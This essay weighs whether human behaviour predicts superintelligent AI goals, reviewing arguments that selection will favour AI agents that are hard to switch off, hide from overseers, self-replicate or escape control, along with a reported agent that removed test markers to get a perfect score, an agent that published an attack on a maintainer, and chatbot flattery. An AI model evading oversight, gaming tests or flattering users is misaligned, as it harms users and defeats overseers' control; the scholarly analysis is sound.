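# Whether human behaviour is a reliable guide to the goals and strategies of superintelligent agents

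## The question, and three reasons human behaviour might carry over

A superintelligence is an agent that far outperforms the best humans in almost every domain of thought. Nobody has yet built one, so predictions about its behaviour have to start from something else, usually people, because they are the only highly intelligent agents anyone has observed at length. People compete, acquire property, dominate one another and have children, and one might expect a cleverer agent to do the same things more effectively.

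Suppose, for example, that a superintelligent agent can use many spare computers. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) points out in *The Superintelligent Will* that software agents can easily make exact copies of themselves. Would the agent fill the computers with copies, as a species fills a habitat? According to the entry *Natural Selection* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, every biological population grows until food, disease, predators or something else checks it. The equivalent for software would be runaway replication, in which copying continues until it uses up the available resources.

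The answer depends partly on why an agent would make copies. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is one it wants because it helps to achieve a final goal. Most parents want their children for their own sake, but a farmer may also want a sixth child because the farm needs workers. An agent could want copies for their own sake, or it could make ten thousand of them to finish some other job sooner. If it only wants the job done, it has no reason to make more copies once they would no longer help.

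### Traits and their causes

Anthropomorphism means attributing human traits to something that is not human, and it is an error when there is no reason to expect the trait. Bostrom borrows the example of old science fiction magazine covers from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. The covers sometimes showed a bug-eyed monster carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artist presumably found the woman attractive and did not consider whether the monster had any reason to. Men are attracted to women because of an evolutionary history that the monster does not share.

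A human trait is evidence about an AI only if whatever causes the trait in people is also at work in the AI. Without that cause, the AI might still have the trait for some other reason, but the human case would not be grounds for expecting it. Three causes might plausibly be shared. Natural selection might shape both people and AI, both might reason in the same way from ends to means, or AI might take on human traits because its makers build it from human writing. Each cause would carry over different traits, such as wanting children, saving money or taking offence.

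### The same process

Natural selection is change in a population that meets three conditions, which the biologist R. C. Lewontin set out in *The Units of Selection* (1970). Individuals differ in form, physiology and behaviour; the different types survive and reproduce at different rates; and parents and offspring correlate in how much they contribute to later generations. Lewontin stressed that these conditions require neither a particular mechanism of inheritance nor scarce resources. Traits could be passed on through culture as well as genes, and two strains of bacteria with more broth than they can use still undergo selection if one divides faster.

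The members of the population don't need to have goals either. Lewontin describes test-tube experiments in which Spiegelman and his colleagues supplied RNA molecules, which want nothing, with raw materials and a copying enzyme. Copying errors produced mutants, and the kind that copied fastest came to fill the tube. In the presence of a substance that hinders RNA synthesis, one mutant doubled every 2.0 minutes, while the original took 4.1. At those rates, if the two started in equal amounts and the materials lasted, the mutant would outnumber the original by more than 40,000 to one after an hour.

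Philosophers have found gaps in Lewontin's conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two variants that leave the same average number of offspring, but one does so in half the time. The population evolves, although on a strict reading it fails the conditions. This gap matters for software because programs might copy themselves at very different speeds.

In animals and plants, what selection favours is wider than a count of offspring. Inclusive fitness is an organism's success in passing on its genes, through its own offspring and through relatives it helps. The philosopher Jonathan Birch (2017), in *The inclusive fitness controversy*, explains the definition that the biologist W. D. Hamilton gave it. One adds up the effects of an organism's behaviour on reproduction, its own and other organisms', and weights each effect by relatedness. A companion result, Hamilton's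 rule, holds that selection increases a trait when

*rb* − *c* > 0,

where *c* is the cost to the organism's own reproduction, *b* the benefit to the recipient's, and *r* the relatedness between them. For full siblings *r* is one half. Help that costs one offspring and gives a sibling three more therefore spreads (0.5 × 3 − 1 = 0.5), and help that gives the sibling only one more does not (0.5 × 1 − 1 = −0.5). Birch grants the critics that Hamilton's definition assumes that such effects simply add up, which in real populations is at best approximately true.

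Evolution explains why people want children, since people who cared nothing for sex or infants left few descendants. However, it did not make people want inclusive fitness itself, as contraception shows. Bostrom would not be surprised if an intelligent alien cared about food, injury, reproduction and protecting its offspring, because the alien would have evolved too. An AI, he argues, need not care even slightly about any of these for its own sake. Someone could build one whose only final goal was to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines.

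Whether an AI would want something like offspring depends on whether anything like selection has acted on it. Selection cannot act on a population of exact duplicates, because they do not vary. But developers make many differing models and keep some of them, and people disagree about how closely this resembles the selection our ancestors went through.

### The same reasoning

A couple saving for a house and a monk saving to rebuild a monastery have very different goals, but both open a bank account. Savings help with almost any future goal that costs money. An agent that can work this out has a reason to save, whether or not it inherited an instinct for thrift. Bostrom makes the same point with tax returns. People with all sorts of aims file them because trouble with the tax authorities would interfere with most of those aims, not because they have a drive to file.

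This cause should be present more reliably in a superintelligence than in people, since a better reasoner overlooks fewer useful steps. The same cause is the basis of instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals will tend to share some instrumental goals, such as surviving and acquiring resources.

Even so, human saving is an imperfect example, because people accumulate wealth partly for social reasons that not every goal-seeking agent would share. Bostrom attributes much of this accumulation to concerns such as status, mates and influence. A superintelligence with no rivals would lack those reasons. He denies that it would then be content with modest resources, because advanced technology could use matter and energy to serve almost any goal. Human behaviour may therefore overstate an AI's demand for resources to the extent that people accumulate wealth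 out of rivalry, and understate it to the extent that they run out of uses for their money.

### The same material

Today's leading AI systems are language models, which developers train in stages. In pre-training, a model learns to predict very large amounts of mostly human text, such as the next words of a news article or an argument on a web forum. After each prediction, an automatic procedure adjusts the numbers inside the model to make the actual continuation more probable. Predicting text well takes some grasp of people. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) give the example of a story in which a woman asks a former colleague for a reference, not knowing that he is after the same job. To continue the story, a model has to represent what each of them believes and wants. After pre-training, developers train the model further to act as an assistant, largely by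 reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a person or a program scores the attempt, and an automatic procedure makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers choose what to score, but they do not write the model's goals into it directly.

A model could acquire the trait of taking offence in this way. People probably take offence because guarding one's reputation was useful in a social species. A language model did not evolve this way, but it has learned from a great deal of writing about insulted people and what they did next. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) at the AI company Anthropic looked for the effects of this learning inside Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had it write short stories about characters who felt each of 171 emotions, including "offended", "insulted" and "indignant", and extracted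 a pattern for each emotion from its internal activity.

Sofroniew and colleagues tested whether such patterns have any effect by artificially strengthening 35 of them while the model chose between pairs of activities, and they calculated a preference score for each activity. Being trusted with something important normally scored 2,465, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. Strengthening the "hostile" pattern while the model read about an activity lowered that activity's score by 303 points on average, and strengthening the "blissful" pattern raised it by 212. The model has no evolved machinery for emotion, and the researchers trace the patterns to pre-training on human text. They do not conclude that the model feels anything, and predicting its behaviour does not require settling that question.

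An incident from February 2026 seems to show the same trait outside the laboratory, though it is weaker evidence than it first appears. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the programming library Matplotlib, rejected code from an AI agent called MJ Rathbun, and the agent then published an article attacking him. Its anonymous operator later came forward, as The Decoder reported in *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, and said that he had neither started the article nor read it before it was published. Shambaugh believed him. But the operator had also given the agent a personality file that described it as a "scientific programming God" and included the instruction "Don't stand down." A person of that description might well have lashed out, so the episode fits the idea that a model acts out a human character. It does not show that a model takes offence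 without being given a touchy character.

Bostrom suggested that a digital mind copied directly from a human brain might inherit that person's motives, although the copying or later enhancement could corrupt them. This warning applies more strongly to a language model, which is a much less exact copy, made from what people happened to write down. Anthropic is unsure that human-like characters will remain a good model of AI behaviour. In its summary of the research, also called *The persona selection model*, it raises the possibility that longer and more intensive training after pre-training will gradually remove the resemblance.

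### One species and two stereotypes

For this question, eight billion people amount to a sample of one, because they all descend from the same ancestors and think with the same kind of brain. Bostrom imagines a space of all possible minds, in which human minds form one small, tight cluster. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem very different to us, but someone comparing their brains might not be able to tell whose was whose. Within that cluster, high intelligence always comes with a childhood, a body that needs food, the prospect of death and a long history of selection. Because they always occur together, nobody can tell from the human case alone which of them human ambition depends on. Other animals help only a little, because they differ from us in intelligence but also evolved.

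Until late in the twentieth century, the only chess players of world-championship strength were human. In 1989 Garry Kasparov, then world champion, told an interviewer that no machine would ever beat him, and that by intelligence he also meant intuition and imagination. In 1996 IBM's computer Deep Blue gave up a pawn against him for a long-term positional advantage, which he called "a wonderful and extremely human move". Kasparov won that match but lost the next one, in 1997. Deep Blue searched ahead through enormous numbers of possible continuations and judged each with a fairly simple rule, without any human intuition about the position.

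Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares retell the story in *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, an online companion to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They use it to warn against two stereotypes: anthropomorphism, which treats AI as human, and what they call mechanomorphism, which treats it as a "mere machine", rigid and incapable of anything inspired. In their view, both assume that a mind must work like a human mind to work at all. An anthropomorphiser sees that the AI works and concludes that it must be humanlike, while Kasparov in 1989 assumed that a machine was not humanlike and concluded that it could not do the work.

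Yudkowsky and Soares believe that superintelligent AI is likely to kill everyone, and they hold arguments for that conclusion to the same standard. They reject the claim that AIs will turn on humanity out of resentment at unpaid labour, because a machine can be highly intelligent without the neural circuitry behind human vengefulness. They also reject the idea that an AI would wipe people out by blindly carrying out an order. They think an AI that was good enough at prediction would know exactly what its operators had meant, and they worry that it would not care.

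The findings on language models complicate the example of the resentful worker. Yudkowsky and Soares object to assuming humanlike emotions "without further argument", and training on human text is a further argument, at least for systems trained that way. It is hardly proof, since a pattern for "offended" inside a model is very different from a grudge against humanity. But they also advise looking at how an AI is made and how it behaves, and anyone who follows that advice will have to treat machine resentment as something to investigate.

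### Goals and strategies

Deep Blue also shows why an agent's goals and its strategies are separate questions. Someone who knew only human chess could have predicted much of its play, such as protecting its king or giving up a pawn for a strong enough position, because the rules of chess reward those moves whoever makes them. But they would have been wrong to expect it to crave the title or lose heart after a blunder. Human behaviour may likewise be a poor guide to a superintelligence's final goals but a good guide to its strategies, at least in outline. Bostrom cautions that we should expect no more than an outline, because we can know that an agent has reason to gather resources without knowing which ingenious method it will use.

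Conversely, a model that had absorbed kindness or vanity from human writing might have familiar goals but pursue them by means no person has ever had, such as running ten thousand copies of itself for an afternoon and then deleting them. The natural human comparison would be a parent if the agent wanted copies for their own sake, or an employer deciding how many people to hire if it wanted their help with something else.

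## The view that natural selection will shape AI as it shaped people

Selection can act on things that have no desire to reproduce, as the experiments with RNA showed. Versions of an AI system that spread faster could likewise come to outnumber the others, whatever they want. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks (2023) uses this idea to forecast that the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish. His premises are that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to favour selfish behaviour. He thinks we can judge both premises without knowing how future AI will work, just as people predicted eclipses before they understood gravity.

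### Variation, retention and fitness

Hendrycks argues that AI systems will meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, which he restates as variation, retention and differential fitness. He expects many different systems because an army, a car maker and a person who wants help with email will each adapt AI to their own purposes. Users will also set different limits, so a careful company might tell its agent never to break the law, while a careless one might tell its agent not to get caught. If a single system took over the world almost overnight, there would be no varied population for selection to act on, but Hendrycks thinks gradual progress by many systems is more likely.

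Retention means that later versions resemble earlier ones. Developers often build a new model by modifying an old one, and even when they train a model from scratch, they reuse designs, data and training tasks that worked before. Traits may also pass sideways between models. bturtel's blog post *Darwin's LLMs* describes a finding by Anthropic researchers that a model can pass its preference for owls to a second model through training data made up only of numbers.

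Differential fitness means that some variants spread more than others. Hendrycks uses web browsers as an example. Microsoft used its monopoly to push Internet Explorer, but the browser became slow and insecure, and people stopped using it. Its successor, Edge, runs on the same underlying technology as its rival Chrome. Chrome spread because people liked it, without any desire of its own to spread.

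An AI system could spread because it is accurate or cheap, or because it seems more useful than it is. People who score a model's answers reward what they believe to be true, so a model that repeats their mistakes may outscore one that corrects them. An agent that is inconvenient to switch off will also tend to outlast one that is easy to switch off.

### How a small advantage grows

Suppose that 1% of the AI agents in use are unusually awkward to switch off, and that as a result they leave 5% more copies per generation than the others do. At the start there are 99 ordinary agents for every awkward one. Each generation multiplies the ratio of awkward agents to ordinary ones by 1.05, so the two kinds are level when

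1.05ⁿ = 99, which gives *n* = ln 99 / ln 1.05 ≈ 94.

After about 94 generations, the awkward agents make up half the population, and after another 94 they make up 99% of it. If a generation lasted 25 years, roughly as it does in people, the first 94 generations would take more than two thousand years. They would take almost eight years with a new generation every month, and less than four days with a new one every hour. This is why Hendrycks counts generations and pays little attention to calendar time. He imagines AI systems that rewrite their own code hundreds or thousands of times an hour.

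Overseers can reverse the trend by removing enough of the awkward agents' copies in each generation. If they remove a fraction *d*, the ratio is multiplied by 1.05 × (1 − *d*) each generation, which is less than one when *d* exceeds about 4.8%. Removing 4% would only delay the takeover, from 94 generations to nearly 580. Removing 10% would halve the ratio about every twelve generations.

The calculation assumes that every copy inherits the trait and that the trait's advantage stays at 5%. It also assumes that overseers can tell which agents have the trait, which is much harder if the trait is skill at avoiding detection.

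### Selfishness and competition

Hendrycks uses "selfish" for behaviour that increases an organism's or a system's own propagation, often at the expense of others. Male lions, for example, often kill cubs fathered by other males, because the mother is then ready to mate again sooner. By one estimate, such killings account for a quarter of all cub deaths. A gene that made lions kind to every cub would soon become less common as the killers' genes spread. Lions don't intend to spread their genes, and Hendrycks likewise doesn't imply any selfish intention when he applies the word to AI. He says that an AI is often behaving selfishly when it takes over a task and leaves a person without a job.

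With such a broad definition, the claim that selection favours selfishness is easy to accept, but it does not by itself imply that AI systems will deceive people or seek power. A translation program that spreads because it is cheap and good, and that puts translators out of work, would count as selfish, yet it need not lie to anyone or resist being switched off. To predict deception and power-seeking, Hendrycks also has to show that they would lead to a system being copied more.

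Hendrycks argues that competition between companies and between countries would shape AI as natural selection shaped people. An agent willing to break the law when nobody will notice has options that a scrupulous agent lacks. It may seldom use them, but it does better when it can. Companies whose agents do better win business, and their rivals either copy those agents or shrink. The same pressure weakens supervision. People check an agent's work carefully at first, but after months of finding nothing to correct, they start to see the checks as an expense. Eventually the agent has a bank account and the power to hire and fire. Armies and governments face similar pressure, because a country that insists on slower human decisions may fear losing to one that does not. If some developers build considerate agents, Hendrycks expects others to build less considerate ones that outcompete them.

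He cites the history of AI as evidence that competition already erodes safety. Deep Blue played chess by explicit rules that its engineers could inspect and explain. The later AlphaZero was given only the rules of the game, learned by playing against itself, and overtook typical human players within two hours, but nobody could work out its strategy by inspecting its code, as engineers could with Deep Blue. Language models then picked up abilities that their developers had neither planned nor foreseen. Within days of ChatGPT's release, users had persuaded it to explain how to build a bomb. This history shows that developers will give up understanding a system for better performance. It is much weaker evidence that selection makes the systems themselves more inclined to spread, since people chose these designs for what they could do.

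### Why altruism might leave people out

Natural selection has also produced a good deal of altruism. Vampire bats regurgitate blood for group members that have failed to feed, and worker ants spend their lives raising the queen's young. So AI systems shaped by selection might also turn out kind. Hendrycks accepts that they might well be kind to one another, but he doubts that the mechanisms behind animal altruism would make them kind to humans.

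Kinship is one of those mechanisms. Relatedness between an AI and a person is effectively zero, so under Hamilton's rule kinship could never favour an AI helping a person at any cost to itself, however large the benefit. Hendrycks points out that we are more closely related to cows than to any AI, and that we would not want AIs to treat us as we treat cows. But two exact copies of one program in a varied population have a relatedness of one, twice that of human siblings, so selection would favour one helping the other whenever the benefit exceeded the cost. Copies might therefore cooperate more closely than any human family. Unrelated AI systems from rival companies would have no such tie, so kinship alone gives no reason to expect all AIs to side together against people.

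Reciprocity can sustain cooperation between strangers, but only if the exchange is worthwhile for both sides. One individual helps another and later receives help in return, or earns a reputation that makes third parties willing to help. People seldom cooperate with ravens because ravens have little to offer them, and Hendrycks expects AIs far more capable than any human to find us about as useful. Reciprocity would then protect people only while AI systems needed something from them. They currently need a great deal from people, including electricity, hardware and repairs.

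Hendrycks argues that competition between groups would not help either, unless groups that included people did better than groups made up entirely of AIs. He notes that chimpanzees cooperate within their own troop and are merciless towards others. He also considers the hope that a more intelligent AI would be more moral. This would keep us safe only if there are moral truths that reasoning can discover, those truths are good for humans, and the AI acts on them. Hendrycks thinks each is possible but would not stake humanity's future on all three being true.

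### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels made a related argument in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They call an AI system evolvable if its components, learning rules and the conditions in which it operates can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution. An agent that wrote and ran altered versions of itself would qualify if the more successful versions went on to write further ones, but a chatbot that stays as its developers released it would not.

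Much depends on who or what decides which versions of an AI system survive. In a breeder scenario, people decide which systems to copy and by what criteria. *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, an article in The Brighter Side of News, gives examples from the paper. Researchers have used this method for years, for instance to improve the instructions they give to language models by producing many variants and keeping the best. In one project, AutoML-Zero, short programs evolved from basic mathematical operations and rediscovered some central ideas of machine learning.

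In an ecosystem scenario, AI systems spread without human control, so whatever spreads best prevails. The biologist Tom Ray built a small digital version, Tierra, more than thirty years ago. Self-copying programs competed for memory and processor time, and Ray set them no goal. Parasites evolved that saved resources by leaving out the copying steps and using those of neighbouring programs. Their hosts evolved resistance, and then other programs evolved to exploit the parasites. Cooperative programs also evolved, and cheats exploited them. These programs were far simpler than a modern language model, so cheating and exploitation clearly do not require intelligence. But Tierra ran in isolation, and its programs had to copy themselves to persist, which most AI systems today do not have to do.

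Researchers disagree about how near the ecosystem scenario is. The Darwin Gödel Machine, an experimental system from 2025, picks a coding agent from an archive, uses a language model to write a modified version, and tests the result. Müller and his co-authors see it as a step towards an ecosystem. The philosopher Maarten Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, replies that people still chose the tests, so the process is closer to domesticating animals.

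Breeding may be less safe than that comparison suggests, because AI developers select for intelligence, which farmers never did. Breeding cows for milk does not make them better at escaping. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, explains the authors' argument that selecting AI systems for intelligence makes them better able to deceive people and escape their control. There may also be more than one breeder. Once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone can copy and alter it. In passages that Boudry quotes, the authors warn that users may then select for traits the developer had tried to remove.

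Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, add that breeders can judge a complex system only by its behaviour, so they may miss rare but catastrophic failures. If a system failed disastrously once in a million tasks, a test of a thousand tasks would miss the failure 999 times out of 1,000.

They also warn that imperfect control selects for whatever escapes it, much as antibiotic use has produced resistant bacteria. In the earlier example, suppose overseers remove 10% of the awkward agents' copies in each generation, but one awkward agent in a thousand is also good at hiding, so they catch only 2% of its copies. The ordinary awkward agents die out. Those that hide well start at one in 100,000 of the whole population and grow by about 2.9% per generation relative to the harmless agents, so they make up half the population after about 400 generations.

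The paper concludes that human control over the reproduction of AI must be absolute and complete. The arithmetic supports a slightly weaker conclusion, since overseers who learned to catch more than 4.8% of the hidden copies would make that strain decline too. But they would have to do this for every new strain, each time before it had spread too far.

The distinction between breeders and ecosystems is also hard to turn into rules. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) find it useful but want measurable thresholds, so that regulators can tell when a system has become evolvable enough to need controls. One threshold might be based on how fast a system's copies multiply after some are removed, though hidden copies would be hard to count.

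The April paper acknowledged that known agents were not capable of full self-replication and that experiments in self-improvement mostly took place in isolated test environments, according to The Brighter Side of News. By July, Müller and colleagues put more weight on what AI systems could already do. Their reply to Boudry cites one experiment in which AI systems replicated without explicit prompting, and another in which they copied themselves onto computers by exploiting security flaws. They accept that neither ability evolved, but say that either could allow an ecosystem to begin.

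### Inheriting improvements

Software can inherit what earlier versions learned, because a developer or an agent can save and copy the improved version. A blacksmith's children, by contrast, do not inherit the muscles he built up at work. Passing on acquired traits is called Lamarckian inheritance, after the biologist who thought living things worked this way. AI systems could also take useful code from unrelated programs, as bacteria pick up resistance genes from other species, and design improvements without waiting for a lucky mutation.

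The effect on speed can be very large. In *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, Lo and Zhao (2026) modelled a population whose members choose between two actions in each generation. Only members whose choice suits current conditions have offspring. The population grows fastest if the share choosing each action matches that action's probability of success. Lo and Zhao then raised the first action's probability of success from 40% to 60%, when only one member in 10,000 already behaved in the way that suited the new conditions.

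With selection alone, the population took about 145 generations to eliminate 99% of the growth it was losing through outdated behaviour, because the right behaviour had to spread from a tiny minority. It took 22 generations when members could also learn, closing 10% of the remaining gap in each generation and passing on the result, and about six when each generation also searched for an improved variant of itself before learning. Lo and Zhao chose the 10% figure, and in this example learning beats selection in the long run only if members close more than about 7.8% of the gap per generation.

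Change in this model is fast because of learning and search, and selection has less influence as the members come to behave alike. A population of AI systems could therefore change very quickly without becoming more selfish, and the direction of change would depend on what their tests rewarded. If the tests reward the wrong thing, a wider search reaches it sooner. Lo and Zhao describe an agent produced by the Darwin Gödel Machine that got a perfect score by removing the markers testers used to detect made-up tool use. The agent had become better at passing the test without fixing the fault, but it was no more inclined to spread.

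Hendrycks suggests that AI agents able to edit their own values could make spreading copies of themselves their only final goal. He expects selection to favour these agents over those that value anything else, and calls this fitness convergence. Humans have not evolved to this point, as their use of contraception shows. If Hendrycks is right, human behaviour would understate how single-minded such an AI could become about copying itself. But his prediction requires competition so severe that any effort spent on something else is fatal. Competition among humans has not been that severe, since people who spend time playing music have not died out.

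### The rabies virus and the gorilla

The rabies virus has no intelligence, but it alters the behaviour of mammals in ways that help it spread. Müller and his co-authors use this example to argue that AI could become dangerous well before it matched human intelligence. In a passage that Boudry quotes, they call artificial general intelligence "an arbitrary threshold in cognitive capacity" and suggest that the point at which AI can evolve towards greater complexity may matter more. They add that AI systems and people draw on some of the same resources, so an efficient self-replicator would sooner or later take what we need to live. Bacteria had no hostile intent when their photosynthesis transformed the Earth's atmosphere and made much of the planet dangerous to earlier life. Rabies is a less frightening precedent because, although it is deadly to its victims, it has not wiped out the species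 it infects. Boudry notes that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts.

The gorilla comparison assumes an AI much more intelligent than we are. Gorillas are far stronger than people, but their survival now depends on what people do with forests, guns and money. The computer scientist Stuart Russell uses the term "gorilla problem" for the prospect of humans ending up in the same position, and Hendrycks draws the same parallel. People rarely set out to harm gorillas, but they do harm them when they clear forests for farmland or timber.

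The comparison assumes that our advantage comes from intelligence and that a more intelligent AI would gain a similar advantage over us. Hendrycks himself attributes our advantage partly to cooperation, without which a human is no match for a lion. The comparison also assumes that the AI would want things that conflict with our needs. Greater intelligence alone does not establish this, so Hendrycks relies on natural selection to explain why the AI would have such goals.

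Gorillas also had no allies with intelligence comparable to that of humans. Boudry makes this point about the large animals that our ancestors hunted to extinction, and he expects that an AI spreading out of control would have to compete with AIs that had remained on our side. Developers can also still create AI systems, test early versions and choose which ones to develop further, while gorillas had no such control over humans.

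## The view that human drives are evolved and AI will lack them

The psychologist Steven Pinker argues in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019) that assuming ambition comes with intelligence confuses intelligence with motivation. The assumption is easy to make because the most intelligent animals we know are people, and many people are ambitious. But Pinker defines intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, and the goal has to come from somewhere else. A thermostat that learned its owner's habits could heat the house better without developing a desire for status. "Being smart is not the same as wanting something," Pinker writes. Humans have both reasoning and goals such as dominating rivals and amassing resources because natural selection, a competitive process, produced both. An AI could have the reasoning without those goals.

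The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun made the same case in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019). They compare intelligence to horns, which can help an animal dominate others but do not make it want to. Female Asian elephants live in close cooperative groups without a clear dominance hierarchy, while the males often fight because only the strongest get to mate. Orangutans live mostly alone, though the males sometimes fight. Zador and LeCun conclude that dominance-seeking correlates more with testosterone than with intelligence.

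The comparison between male and female elephants is the strongest part of this evidence, because males and females of one species presumably differ little in intelligence. But female elephants still look for food, avoid danger and raise calves. Every animal has instincts of this kind, so no comparison among animals can show intelligence without them. For that, Zador and LeCun rely on the argument that AI did not go through natural selection, so it had no need to evolve a survival instinct.

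Boudry offers chess computers as an example. Developers have selected them for playing strength for decades, and they now far outplay any grandmaster but are no harder to control than before. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a chess program represents only the game, not itself or the possibility of being switched off, so it has never been in a position to resist.

In a public exchange about the article, archived as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, Russell objected that a robot sent to fetch coffee has a reason to stay switched on even if it has no survival instinct. Hendrycks would instead object to the assumption that AI has no history of selection.

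### Degrees of Darwinian evolution

Boudry and the philosopher Simon Friederich reply to Hendrycks in *The Selfish Machine?* (*Philosophical Studies*, 2025). They don't dispute that AI systems may meet Lewontin's conditions, but they argue that the conditions are only a minimum, and that two populations can both meet them and still evolve in very different ways.

They borrow a framework from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who places evolving populations in a "Darwinian space" with several dimensions. One is how accurately parents' traits are copied. Another is how much an individual's success depends on its own features rather than on luck. A third is whether small changes in an organism bring small changes in its success, so that a population can improve step by step. Animals that reproduce sexually are typical Darwinian populations on most of these dimensions. Most computer viruses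 are marginal, because they spread at different rates but do not mutate. Empires are marginal too, since they grow at different rates but have no clear offspring.

Boudry and Friederich find it unclear whether variation among future AI systems will come mainly from copying errors or from deliberate changes. In animals and plants, new variation comes largely from mutation and from the reshuffling of genes in sex. DNA is copied very accurately, with at most about one mutation per ten billion base pairs in each generation, and mutations occur whether or not they would be useful. At present, variation among AI systems comes from deliberate changes, because a copied model file normally matches the original exactly.

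AI lineages also share far more with each other than animal lineages do. A lion inherits its genes from two parents and cannot pick up a useful one from a neighbour. AI companies borrow from competitors all the time, especially when some of them publish their models. If one company finds a way to make its models more accurate and its rivals adopt it within months, every lineage improves and none has to die out, so selection between lineages has less effect. But sharing does not rule out evolution by selection. Bacteria also swap genes freely, as Boudry and Friederich acknowledge, and they still evolve resistance to antibiotics.

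Unlike evolved organisms, AI can also undergo large redesigns, because engineers can discard a design and start again. Biological evolution moves mostly by small steps, and each intermediate form has to survive.

Boudry and Friederich give most weight to foresight. Aircraft designers use trial and error, but they also know some aerodynamics, so they can predict which changes are worth trying. Foresight can guide both which variants are made and which are kept, and the choice of which to keep matters more. Even if a developer altered models entirely at random, the result would depend on which ones the developer kept.

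Lewontin's conditions apply regardless of who or what does the selecting, so they cover selection by a dog breeder as well as by a drought. Hendrycks notes in an appendix that the distinction between natural and artificial selection has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich agree, but they think the distinction is crucial for forecasting. They argue that Hendrycks uses the broad definition to show that selection will act on AI, and then predicts selfishness from the effects of selection in nature.

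### Dogs

Biologists usually call an animal domesticated if people control its reproduction. By that standard, house cats are at best half domesticated, since most of them choose their own mates. AI systems easily meet the standard, because people decide what to build, test and release. GPT-5, for example, did not come about through GPT-4 competing in the wild and making slightly different copies of itself.

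Breeders of many kinds of dog have selected for meekness and obedience. Owners may put down dogs that bite people, or at least keep them from breeding, so aggression towards people lowers a dog's fitness. The dogs vary, inherit their temperaments, and leave different numbers of puppies, so they meet all of Lewontin's conditions. Yet the outcome is close to the opposite of selfishness. Boudry and Friederich expect developers to weed out AI systems that show signs of deceit or power-seeking. Such selection would turn the advantage of the awkward agents in the earlier growth example into a handicap.

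The comparison with dogs understates their case in one respect. Breeders started with wolves, which already fought, mated and guarded their food, and dogs still do all three. AI systems have no such ancestors, so an urge to reproduce would have to come from something in their design or training. A system without that urge would not want copies of itself for their own sake, and the number of copies would depend on how many people had a use for them.

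One could still call a popular AI system selfish in Hendrycks's broad sense, because it spreads. Boudry and Friederich think this description explains very little when people do the selecting. Cocker spaniels have floppy ears because people like floppy ears and breed dogs that have them. Saying that the dogs' genes manipulate breeders by producing floppy ears adds nothing to that explanation.

### Why fierce competition can make products safer

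Boudry and Friederich argue that market competition rewards whatever customers and regulators reward, which can include safety. They are replying to the objection that competing companies may not act as careful breeders, because each wants to beat the others and together they may produce something that none of them intended.

Airlines and aircraft makers compete hard, and flying has become much safer. Passengers care a lot about safety, so airlines publish their safety records and investigate accidents thoroughly. A careless company can fail. After the 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie revealed serious security failures, the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Better engineering and national and international regulation also made flying safer.

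Nuclear power is their other example. Safety standards rose over the decades, although early critics predicted that competition to build cheap reactors would weaken them. Nuclear energy now causes very few deaths for the energy it produces, even counting its accidents. Some analysts think regulators have gone too far and held back a technology that could have reduced air pollution.

These cases show that competition doesn't always make technology more dangerous, but they are less useful for predicting its effect on AI. A plane crash is public, investigators can usually find its cause, and the airline's own customers are among the dead. An AI system that flatters its user or exceeds its permissions may harm people who never bought it, or may go unnoticed, in which case customers can't punish the company for the failure.

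Boudry and Friederich recognise some of this difficulty and say that regulating AI may well be harder than regulating nuclear reactors. Reactor engineers can list the ways a core might melt and guard against each one, but AI has too many uses for anyone to make such a list, and its developers often cannot explain why a system behaves as it does. Boudry and Friederich still see no reason why a wider range of uses should favour selfish systems, since more uses also mean more people testing AI by more criteria. This is a good answer to Hendrycks, whose argument requires selection to favour selfishness, but it is less reassuring to anyone worried about harm in general.

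### Flattery instead of domination

The systems researcher Francis Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, traces drives back to autopoiesis, or self-production, which is older than rivalry. A living thing dies if it stops rebuilding its own parts. Natural selection corrects mistakes by killing the organisms that make them, so organisms evolved internal checks that catch mistakes sooner. For example, an animal spits out a bitter berry before the poison can kill it. Hunger, pain and fear work in the same way. Animals also competed for limited resources, so many evolved a drive to acquire as much as they could and to keep others away from it.

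AI systems do not maintain themselves. Data centre staff keep the electricity on, and if it failed, the model would stop without doing anything to restore it. People keep the systems that satisfy their users. Heylighen therefore expects AI to be submissive, even slavishly eager to please, and sees nothing in its selection or training that would give it a desire for power. He worries instead that a chatbot which agrees with everything can strengthen unhealthy beliefs, and cites cases where people became paranoid, developed psychosis or killed themselves after a chatbot encouraged them.

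Heylighen's description of the machinery is right for a chatbot that only answers questions. It is less certain to be right for an agent that can rent and pay for computers, which could act to keep itself running if a task gave it a reason to. His argument implies only that the agent would not do so out of an instinct for self-preservation.

Flattery by AI models also complicates the view that people can breed AI to suit themselves. Developers rewarded answers that people rated highly, and people rated agreeable answers highly, so models became too agreeable. This behaviour is submissive, as Heylighen would predict, but it is also a harmful trait that hardly any developers meant to select.

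### What breeders cannot see

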